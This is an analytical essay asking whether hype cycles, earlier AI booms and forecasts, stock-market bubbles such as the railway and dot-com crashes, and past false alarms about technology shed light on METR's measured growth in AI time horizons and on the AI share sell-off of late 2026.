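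### How often technologies follow the curve

The claim is hard to test because Gartner allows so many exceptions. Linden and Fenn describe "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, that skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among them AI, repeat the cycle, "ghosts" work but never find enough users, and others die before the plateau. Almost any history fits one of these descriptions, so the claim can be wrong only about whether most technologies follow the full cycle. Gartner's analysts also use judgement to place technologies on the chart. They agree on the positions among themselves and, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, consider media coverage, stock-market activity and questions from clients.

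*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reviews two decades of Gartner's charts. Its author, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, had found no earlier review. More than 200 technologies appeared on the charts. Over 50 appeared for only one year, and about a fifth of those that Gartner followed for several years became obsolete before they reached wide use. Mullany found only a handful that Gartner spotted early and that then moved along the curve roughly as predicted. Other technologies appeared late. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, notes that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already recovering from a trough that no earlier chart had shown.

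In 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures are right, about half of breakthrough technologies enter the trough, and the four in ten of those that recover make up the fifth. These classifications depend heavily on who makes them. Mullany's handful of technologies that followed the hype cycle included cloud computing and 3D printing, but The Economist thinks that cloud computing rose with no bust and that home 3D printers never recovered from theirs.

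Academic work gives the cycle little more support. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) concludes from the histories of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors that the patterns "vary a lot". *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as proof that most go through all five stages, but Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, describe that study as a ranking exercise. They calculated six indices from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017 and ranked augmented reality first. Their summary doesn't mention testing whether the technologies followed the predicted path.

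Gerard's main objection is that promoters tend to invoke the cycle when their product is in the trough, which is when they have the least evidence that it will recover. By The Economist's figures, the chance of recovery is about 40%.

### Expectations and abilities

Even a reliable hype cycle would be little help in interpreting METR's chart, because the cycle tracks what people expect of a technology and the chart tracks what AI models can do. Linden and Fenn separate the two themselves, placing the peak of hype at a time when products work badly and almost nobody uses them. They attribute the cycle's regularity to people rather than to the technology. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) treats the cycle as the sum of two curves, a burst of expectation and a slower S-curve of technical maturity, and adds that researchers have barely worked out how the two interact.

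Expectations of generative AI fell while its abilities grew. When The Economist published its column in August 2024, the share prices of Western AI firms had fallen 10% in a month, and the proportion of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. The next month OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models behind the faster doubling of time horizons. According to Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, its analysts judged in 2025 that generative AI had passed its peak and entered the trough. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose more than fivefold over the following months, so the trough did not reflect a plateau in ability.

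Disappointment with AI can still reflect real problems with deployment. Gartner (2026) reports that companies' worries have moved from what models can do to reliability and return on investment. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, although more than 60% expect to within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. These figures fit Naam's finding that performance inside companies lags behind benchmarks.

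### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

Earlier AI booms are a closer comparison than 3D printers because they involved the same goal and sometimes the same people. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten scientists would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems but set no test of success. The nearest thing to a measurement came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

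Simon made the best-known predictions. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that people exaggerate the 1960 prediction, because in context Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage only determines which jobs people would keep, and Simon was still claiming that machines would be technically able to do all of them. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), quotes Simon, also in 1960, expecting to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade".

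The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecasts for advanced AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that the explosion of scientific progress he expected to follow would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

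The most quoted prediction is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. Muehlhauser doubts the whole article, whose writer called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

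Most of the field was more cautious than Simon or the *Life* article. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The median answer therefore lay between 1992 and 2022.

### The Lighthill report

Machine translation lost its funding first, after a committee sponsored by American government agencies reported in 1966 that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics, to assess AI. As McCarthy notes in his review, Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds to withdraw support from Donald Michie's laboratory in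 Edinburgh.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973), published with replies from Michie and others, approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence meant to join them. Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program looks for a proof or a chess move by trying, say, ten options at each step, a ten-step problem has ten billion possible sequences, and each further step multiplies the work by ten. If computers double in speed every two years, they can search one more step in the same time only about every 6.6 years. This explained why programs that did well on small demonstrations failed on real problems, regardless of how enthusiastic people were about AI.

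Haigh disputes the claim, made in many histories, that an "AI winter" followed, lasting from about 1974 to 1980. The main American association for AI researchers, a section of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, doubling about every 3.3 years. By then, one in eleven of the parent association's members belonged to it. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and a few elite laboratories did suffer when Congress told the Pentagon's research agency to fund only work with a military use. Still, the growth suggests that later writers mistook the experience of a few famous laboratories for that of the whole field. Another historian of AI, Nils Nilsson, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

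### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The promises of the 1980s were narrower. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, checked and completed customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year in total. These were the companies' own estimates, but they did measure how useful the systems were, and the 1960s had no such measurements.

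The rules were hard to maintain. R1 had fewer than 1,000 of them around 1980 and more than 6,000 by 1987, and its engineers expected to change about half of them every year. The number of rules grew roughly exponentially, but so did the work of keeping them correct, because specialists and programmers had to write each one by hand. Companies had also bought expensive computers specialised for AI programs, and that market collapsed in 1987 when ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace them. Minsky and another researcher, Roger Schank, had warned in 1984 that the enthusiasm was out of control and would end in disappointment. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the boom as a government-funded bubble and dates the start of the real AI winter, a two-decade slump, to its bursting.

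Much of the government money came in response to Japan, which in 1981 announced a ten-year plan called the Fifth Generation to build intelligent computers. The machines were meant to make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, and by 1992 the prototypes had nearly reached the lower figure. Hardly anyone used them. Conventional computers had improved faster than the planners expected, and faster inference did not produce the conversation, translation and expert advice that the plan had also promised. The project shows that a team can nearly meet a numerical target and still fail if the target has little connection to what people want.

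### Did any earlier boom have a trend like today's?

Simon and Good did not base their predicted dates on a series of measurements, and counts of expert systems and their rules did not measure growth in ability. Computer chess is the best exception. The chess rating system gives a player rated 400 points above an opponent odds of ten to one, and a player 120 points above odds of about two to one. The program Mac Hack was rated about 1,500 in 1967, and Belle was rated about 2,250 in 1983. That is a gain of 47 points a year, so a program's odds against a fixed opponent doubled roughly every two and a half years.

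Garry Kasparov, the strongest human player, was rated about 2,800 in the 1990s. Extending the line from Belle predicts a program of his strength in 1995, and IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. That simple extrapolation from more than a decade of measured progress would have been off by two years, while Simon's forecast, made without data, was off by 30.

However, the match had few of the consequences that early researchers had expected. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that getting to the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. The chess trend is therefore good evidence both that a measured rate can persist to a chosen threshold and that people can misjudge what the threshold means.

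METR's chart is broader than a chess rating because it shows how general-purpose models perform on hundreds of different tasks. Another difference is that the early programs needed exponentially more computation for each further step, whereas time horizons have themselves grown exponentially. The old failures are therefore much more relevant to claims about what longer horizons will lead to than to the claim that horizons are lengthening.

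### Scoring old forecasts

Famous quotations make a poor sample, so several researchers have tried to collect forecasts systematically. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. None of the dates that had already passed proved right. To turn loose statements into single years, Armstrong and Sotala took the midpoint of a range and the middle opinion from a group. They did not adjust the date when the predicted machine was somewhat below or above human level.

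They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but they had misread their spreadsheet. Katja Grace, a researcher who reanalysed the data, noticed that it had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the dated forecasts in a published collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who talk to one another provide fewer independent forecasts than their number suggests.

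Forecasts of technology in general have done better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts score forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others. In their study, forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and quantitative methods predicted dates best. Schnaars, by contrast, had found most forecasts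 too high, perhaps because he looked largely at markets for new products.

All these scores depend on how the auditors treated vague forecasts. Suppose a collection has 100 forecasts, of which 36 came true, 24 failed and 40 are too vague to judge. The hit rate is 60% if the auditor drops the vague ones, but the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. Because of such problems, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn little from past exercises about how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead tend to be. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and there was rarely a simple method to compare their forecasts with. Without such a comparison, an 80% hit rate is hard to interpret, because most of the events may have been ones that anyone would have expected.

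### Overhyped before, overhyped now?

The argument from earlier booms is that experts have promised human-level AI since the 1950s and been wrong each time, so they are probably wrong again. Those failures do justify giving little weight to a researcher's confidence on its own, since Simon and Minsky knew as much about the subject as anyone alive and were arguing from a few impressive demonstrations. The failures also justify suspicion of forecasts that keep putting human-level AI about 20 years away.

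Earlier booms provide a very weak base rate because there are so few of them. If there were two, one ending in the 1970s and one in the late 1980s, and neither produced what its leaders promised, Laplace's correction gives the next one a 25% chance of success, with a 95% range of 1% to 71%. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* describes another "forgotten wave", the effort around 2000 to make web pages readable by software assistants. Counting it as a failure lowers the estimate to 20%. Deep learning, from 2012, could also be counted as a separate wave, and as a success, since it put speech and image recognition into everyday products. That raises the estimate to 33%. Haigh would remove the 1970s winter from the list but keep Simon's failed promises.

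The cases were also selected by outcome, like Mueller's failed prophecies. People remember the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s as hype because winters followed. Haigh notes that forecasters in the same era were also too optimistic about computer graphics, databases and communication through computers, but that engineers eventually surpassed those predictions. Few histories call them hype. Gartner's charts are a fairer sample because analysts chose the technologies before they knew the outcomes, but the charts track adoption and attention, not how fast abilities grew.

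A forecast can also fail only in its timing. Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. If a two-year forecast were off by the same factor of four, the event would still happen within eight years.

The critics who were right about the early booms gave specific reasons. Lighthill pointed to the combinatorial explosion, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely on skills and background understanding that nobody could write down as rules. Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus would have convinced him at the time. An equivalent objection today would have to identify something that keeps current methods from working on harder tasks. The most likely candidate is that reinforcement learning needs results a program can check.

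## Do investment bubbles say anything about the technology beneath them?

Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026 while METR was reporting fast progress. On 5 November the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high (Fitzgerald, 2026, *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*). By 1 December the broader S&P 500 was also in a correction and had lost its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

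Share prices, the money people invest in a technology and spend on using it, and what the technology can do are separate quantities that often change in different ways, so a fall in share prices doesn't necessarily mean that AI is less capable than people thought. *The Conflation Problem* (Pellon, 2026) criticises the writer Cory Doctorow for moving from the claim that companies have an incentive to hype AI to the claim that AI doesn't work. Pellon thinks the evidence about what AI can do doesn't depend on investors' mood. That is true of evidence about today's models, but investors' mood can affect future models, because companies need money to build them.

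### Booms that crash and booms that don't

Economists usually define a bubble as a price above an asset's fundamental value, which is what all its future profits are worth today. Nobody can observe future profits, so investors can justify almost any price at the time. The Nobel laureate Eugene Fama defines a bubble more strictly, as an irrational strong rise in price "that implies a predictable strong decline", and doubts that anyone has found a way to identify one.

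In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You took up Fama's challenge by replacing the idea of fundamental value with two measurable events. A run-up occurs when an American industry's shares return at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the whole market, and at least 50% over five years. A crash occurs if the shares then fall 40% from a peak within the next two years. Between 1928 and 2012 they found 40 run-ups, of which 21 (53%) crashed, compared with 14% for an industry in any two-year period. The risk rose with the size of the run-up, with 20% crashing after a rise of 50% and 80% (12 out of 15) after a rise of 150%. In 31 other countries, 53 of 107 run-ups crashed.

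Fama was still right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years, and the 19 that didn't gained 46%, so someone who bought into all 40 would have roughly broken even. Healthcare shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose more than 65% a year for another three years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices first climbed another 30% on average, which makes betting against a bubble expensive. Investors usually do that by borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. As the finance professor Itay Goldstein explained to Penn Today, an investor who borrows and sells at $100 makes $40 if the price drops to $60, but loses $50 if it reaches $150 first and the lender's fees force the investor to buy back at that price.

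The 40 cases are also not all independent. Four of them are computer software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment in the late 1990s, which were part of the dot-com boom. Another group comes from 1928 and 1929. If all 40 were independent, the 95% range for the crash rate would be about 37% to 68%, but the overlap makes the true range wider.

A second careful study, Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015), found much lower rates in whole national stock markets from 1900 to 2014, including some that wars and revolutions had closed. He counted a boom when a market doubled in one year, or alternatively in three, and a crash when it had lost at least half its value one or five years later.

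| | Greenwood and colleagues | Goetzmann, one-year booms | Goetzmann, three-year booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doubled | A US industry | A national market | A national market |
| Number of booms | 40 | 72 | 460 |
| What counts as a crash | 40% below a later peak, within two years | Below half the boom's level, five years on | Below half the boom's level, five years on |
| Booms that crashed | 53% | 15% | 10% |
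| Crash rate in general | 14% | 6% | 6% |

The main reason for the gap, according to Greenwood and colleagues, is that the two studies measure losses from different points. Suppose shares stand at 100 after a run-up, climb to 180 and then drop to 105. In the first study, this is a crash because shares have fallen 42% from their peak. Goetzmann compares the end of the period with the end of the boom, so he would record a 5% gain. His threshold of a 50% fall is also harder to reach, and a national market includes many industries, most of which may have had no boom.

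So the two studies answer different questions. The 53% is the relevant figure for an investor who wants to know whether to expect a frightening fall, while the lower figures are relevant for one who plans to hold shares for five years and is worried about losing half their value. Both studies find that a boom raises the risk, to between 1.7 and four times its usual level. Goetzmann also emphasises how much investors can miss out on by acting on an early alarm. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled around 1602 and didn't return to their earlier price until 1683.

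Greenwood and colleagues found that the run-ups that ended in a crash more often had rising volatility, many new share issues, new companies outperforming old ones, and accelerating prices. Growth in the industry's sales didn't help predict crashes in the American data, although it had some predictive power abroad. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue is therefore weak evidence of whether their shares will crash.

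For *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Guo (2026) asked Greenwood in January to apply these signs to AI companies. Greenwood thought their shares looked expensive, though less so than shares at the peak of past bubbles. Volatility had risen in parts of the market, but prices weren't accelerating much. He called it an "early bubble" but warned that the signs are far from certain. The November corrections were much smaller than the 40% fall that he and his colleagues count as a crash.

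### Which technologies attract bubbles

These studies select industries and markets because their prices rose. Judging whether bubbles are evidence about the underlying technology requires a sample chosen by technology, including technologies that nobody speculated on. Goldfarb and Kirsch assembled one in *Bubbles and Crashes*, using 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They took the list from research on long waves of economic growth, read old newspapers to learn what investors believed, and reconstructed share prices where no database existed. They then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent technologies, such as the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery.

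Some of these innovations set off speculation and others didn't, and their importance was a poor predictor of which ones did. During the radio bubble, a share in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. The price didn't recover until the 1960s, by which time the company earned most of its money from television. Insulin, which turned diabetes in children from a fatal disease into a treatable one, attracted no speculation, and neither did the laser.

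Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology, and who will.
- "Pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it and whose shares people can buy.
- A story that brings investors' beliefs into line, often after a dramatic event such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic.
- Novice investors.

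Their best illustration compares two cities that adopted the same electric lamps. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed his company. They meant to hold their shares, hardly anyone traded them, and no bubble followed. In London, the company with the British rights to Brush's system was part of a speculative boom in 1882. In five months, British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital, and in mid-May the British Brush company's shares lost £600,000 in value over three trading days. Traders on the London exchange settled accounts only every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford. The lamps were equally good in both cities, so the London bubble can't have been evidence about them.

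Some technologies that the theory ranked as likely to produce a bubble never did. Goldfarb and Kirsch also define a bubble partly by the presence of novices and a shared story, two of the factors they use to predict one, so the theory and the cases agree partly by definition. This affects only which cases they label bubbles, not their count of price booms and busts.

AI has at least two of the four factors. People can see that it is useful, as they could with electric light, but they don't know which companies will profit. It also has a powerful story. The evidence on pure plays is mixed. Commoncog's *What Is a Tech Bubble?* argues that the dot-com boom is a poor model for AI because the most sought-after AI companies are private, so ordinary investors have had to buy shares in chipmakers and large technology companies instead. According to the theory, this should make a bubble less likely,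 or at least limit it to professional investors. In London, by contrast, the public could easily buy shares in lighting companies, and journalists made this part of their story about electric light.

### Railways and websites

British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, after a boom that Goldfarb and Kirsch describe as several times larger than the dot-com bubble relative to the economy. Pellon notes that Parliament had approved more than 9,000 miles of track. Companies left much of it unbuilt, but over those five years the network still grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000, and passenger numbers rose from about 34 million to about 67 million a year.

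These figures also explain why the shares fell. Twice as many passengers were spread over more than two and a half times as much track, so each mile carried about a quarter fewer people. Many of the new lines competed with existing ones or served smaller towns, so each pound invested earned less. Investors were right that people would travel by train, but they overestimated how much profit would be left after so many lines were built.

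The dot-com years followed a similar course. The Nasdaq stood at about 1,000 in August 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, a loss of 77%. Adjusted for inflation, it didn't recover until January 2018. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the online toy shop eToys, which had a market value of $7.7 billion in February 2000, more than that of Toys "R" Us. Its yearly sales were about $30 million, which Toys "R" Us sold in a day. By March 2001 eToys had closed. Its founder was right that people would buy toys online, though, and American online retail sales rose through the worst years of the crash, from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002.

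Transistor counts also kept to the pace of Moore's law through the dot-com crash, so a forecaster who had read the Nasdaq's fall as a sign that the law was ending would have been wrong. Railways and the internet can't show that use of a technology always survives a crash, since people remember them because they lasted. Goldfarb and Kirsch mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended public interest in airships.

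William Quinn and John Turner argue in *The Bubble Triangle* that some bubbles do good because they encourage innovation and fund projects that more cautious investors would have refused. Investors often lose their money, while railway passengers and internet users benefit from what it paid for.

### The traffic that doubled every 100 days

A false estimate of internet traffic growth also spread during the dot-com boom. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year, and executives and journalists repeated the claim for years. Also in 1998, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman collected what data they could find and concluded that traffic was doubling about once a year.

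The claim had been true for a short time. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on the main American networks grew from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days, when the web had just reached the general public. Over the next six years it grew to between 80,000 and 140,000 terabytes a month, or about one doubling a year. Doubling every 100 days would have increased traffic nearly four million-fold over those six years, but it grew between 53- and 93-fold.

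People kept believing the figure mainly because few could check it. Network companies treated their traffic as a trade secret, and the government had stopped running the main network and publishing its statistics in 1995. The most prominent source of the claim was WorldCom, which owned the largest network and benefited when investors believed in rapid growth. People also confused the capacity companies were installing with the traffic it carried. A competitor whose own traffic only doubled each year could conclude that WorldCom was winning all the new customers, which seemed to strengthen the case for building faster.

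Telephone and network companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre to meet the expected demand, and most of it was still unused when the crash came. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Traffic kept growing quickly through the crash, roughly quadrupling between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002. Investors lost money because they had expected it to double faster than it did.

METR's chart is much easier to check than the traffic claim was, because METR publishes results that outsiders can reanalyse. The parallel is closer for demand, because investors who build data centres need to know how fast people will buy AI services. A doubling time for the difficulty of software tasks doesn't measure that, just as network capacity didn't measure traffic. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work would matter a great deal if customers pay for the work.

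### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Worry about the cost of AI set off the autumn's falls in share prices. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, describes a drop of more than 3.5% in the Nasdaq on 30 October, its second bad day in a row, as investors wondered whether the money spent on AI would ever be earned back. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) attributes a later 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 to the American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 7.36% on 4 December amid renewed doubts that AI sales could cover the cost of infrastructure.

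Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) grew from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion by the spring of 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined figure at $100 billion by July. Whether this is enough to justify the investment depends on how long the equipment lasts. If companies spend $1 trillion on chips and data centres that are useful for five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year, the equipment must earn about $264 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in July would cover less than 40% of that even if running costs were zero. Other companies also sell AI services, so the true gap is smaller, and it would close quickly if revenue kept doubling every year.

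Krugman's *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) compares the total value of American shares with the size of the economy. At the end of September, this ratio was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com bubble, and AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. Such prices might be justified if AI greatly raised growth or shifted income from workers to owners of capital, but Krugman points out that the companies investors are buying would also have to keep the profits. Competition could prevent that, since Chinese models whose weights anyone can download already provide most of the performance of the best models at a fraction of the cost.

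If Krugman is right, progress in AI could itself cause a crash. Good models would become cheap and plentiful, which would benefit customers, but the companies that had spent the most would be unable to charge enough to recover their costs, as happened to the railways. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" but expects it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even to transform it. Krugman says he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble twenty years earlier. He adds that the dot-com bust came in stages, with an initial fall about as large as AI's by late November and then a period of calm, so the size of AI's fall is a poor guide to how it will end.

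### From a crash to slower progress

A crash could slow AI down mainly by leaving less money for computing power. Large technology companies pay for much of their equipment from profits, but they and the specialist AI companies also raise money by borrowing and selling shares, which becomes more expensive when investors are frightened. Companies would then order fewer chips, though they would probably still finish data centres under construction and use the chips already on order. Models trained a year or two later would therefore have less computing power than they otherwise would have had.

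The size of the effect depends on how much of the growth in time horizons comes from growth in computing power, and how much from other sources such as better training methods. Let a be the share that comes from computing power and c the proportion by which a crash reduces the growth of computing power. If the contributions simply add, a doubling time of four months becomes

4 / (1 − a × c)

months. Nobody knows a with any precision, so the table gives a range.

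| Share of growth due to computing power | Doubling time if growth in computing power halves | Doubling time if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 6.4 months | 16 months |

At the present pace, going from a two-hour time horizon to a working month takes about 26 months. In the middle row, it would take 34 months if the growth of computing power halves and 51 months if it stops. So a severe crash might delay the milestone by about two years, and a milder one by eight months. The delay would be longer if researchers also need more computing power to find better training methods, because the other sources of progress would then slow too.

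Computing power would probably not stop growing altogether. The same chip performance gets cheaper every year, so a constant budget buys more computing power. Companies could also buy data centres from bankrupt owners at a discount, much as later internet companies bought unused fibre. But the internet had years of spare capacity to grow into after 2000, and AI companies may have much less if they are already using most of their chips.

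A crash can also slow a technology through politics. After the lighting bubble burst in 1882, Parliament passed restrictive legislation with the gas companies' support, and Goldfarb and Kirsch report that London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had electric light. In November 2026, American voters first backed limits on data centres, and the shares then fell because investors expected more limits.

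## How often do alarms prove false?

People who doubt warnings about AI often point out that earlier warnings about technology came to nothing. That argument depends partly on how many of those warnings were false, and two teams that tried to count false alarms reached nearly opposite answers. Hansen and Tickner (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter) examined 88 cases in which critics accused regulators of overreacting to a health or environmental risk, and agreed with the critics about four. The forecasting researchers Green and Scott Armstrong studied 26 alarms about environmental disaster and judged all of them false, as Green reports in *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011).

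### Eighty-eight accusations of overreaction

Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a suspected danger before anyone has proved it exists. Critics say this leads to many "false positives", or regulations against risks that turn out to be minor or imaginary. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague searched the literature for examples, using terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics of regulation.

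A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The researchers relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and then on individual journal articles. They usually did not count a case as false if expert panels disagreed.

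| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still open | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected a fungal blight to ruin the corn harvest and had farmers plant extra, but the blight did far less damage than it had the year before. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. The third is the 1976 swine flu campaign. The fourth is American regulators' long reluctance to let companies kill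 bacteria in food with radiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers.

Hansen and Tickner's rules for counting false positives exclude some obvious false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link, and most of the original authors withdrew their support, but some British parents had already stopped vaccinating their children. This isn't a false positive under those rules because no government restricted the vaccine.

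The standard of proof excludes many more cases, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. Most reviews of mobile phones found no harm from less than ten years of use, but evidence about longer use was scarce, so the case remained unresolved. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

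The share of false alarms changes greatly with the counting rule, even if every scientific verdict stays the same:

| Rule | False | Cases counted | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's own | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Only cases judged real or false | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Unregulated alarms also count as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Open cases also count as false | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The last two rows understate how often the people who raised the alarms were right. For example, the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women before its maker withdrew it.

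The number of real risks may also be too high. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, says that the first version of the audit, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. If half of the 28 real risks belonged among the open cases, the figure in the second row would rise from 13% to 22%.

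None of these percentages is the share of all alarms that prove false, because the 88 cases include only alarms that someone had claimed were false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. But they didn't search for ignored dangers in the same way. The agency had collected those separately, as case studies chosen to illustrate the problem.

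### Twenty-six alarms, all judged false

Green and Armstrong forecast the outcome of the alarm over man-made global warming using structured analogies, a method in which experts name similar past situations and the forecaster predicts from how those turned out. They searched the literature, asked experts and posted appeals online for other cases of widespread alarm over serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. They kept 26 of the 71 suggestions they received. Each alarm had to involve a prediction of human catastrophe from the effects of human activity on the physical environment, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, come with calls for strong action, and have a known outcome.

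Green and Armstrong then scored the forecasts themselves. A forecast got 1 if it was accurate, 0 if the effect was minor or absent, and −1 if events went the opposite way. Armstrong presented the results to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in March 2011, in testimony titled *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. No forecast scored 1. Governments had intervened in 23 cases, and Green and Armstrong thought the intervention did harm in 20 of them. They called the findings preliminary and invited others to score the cases.

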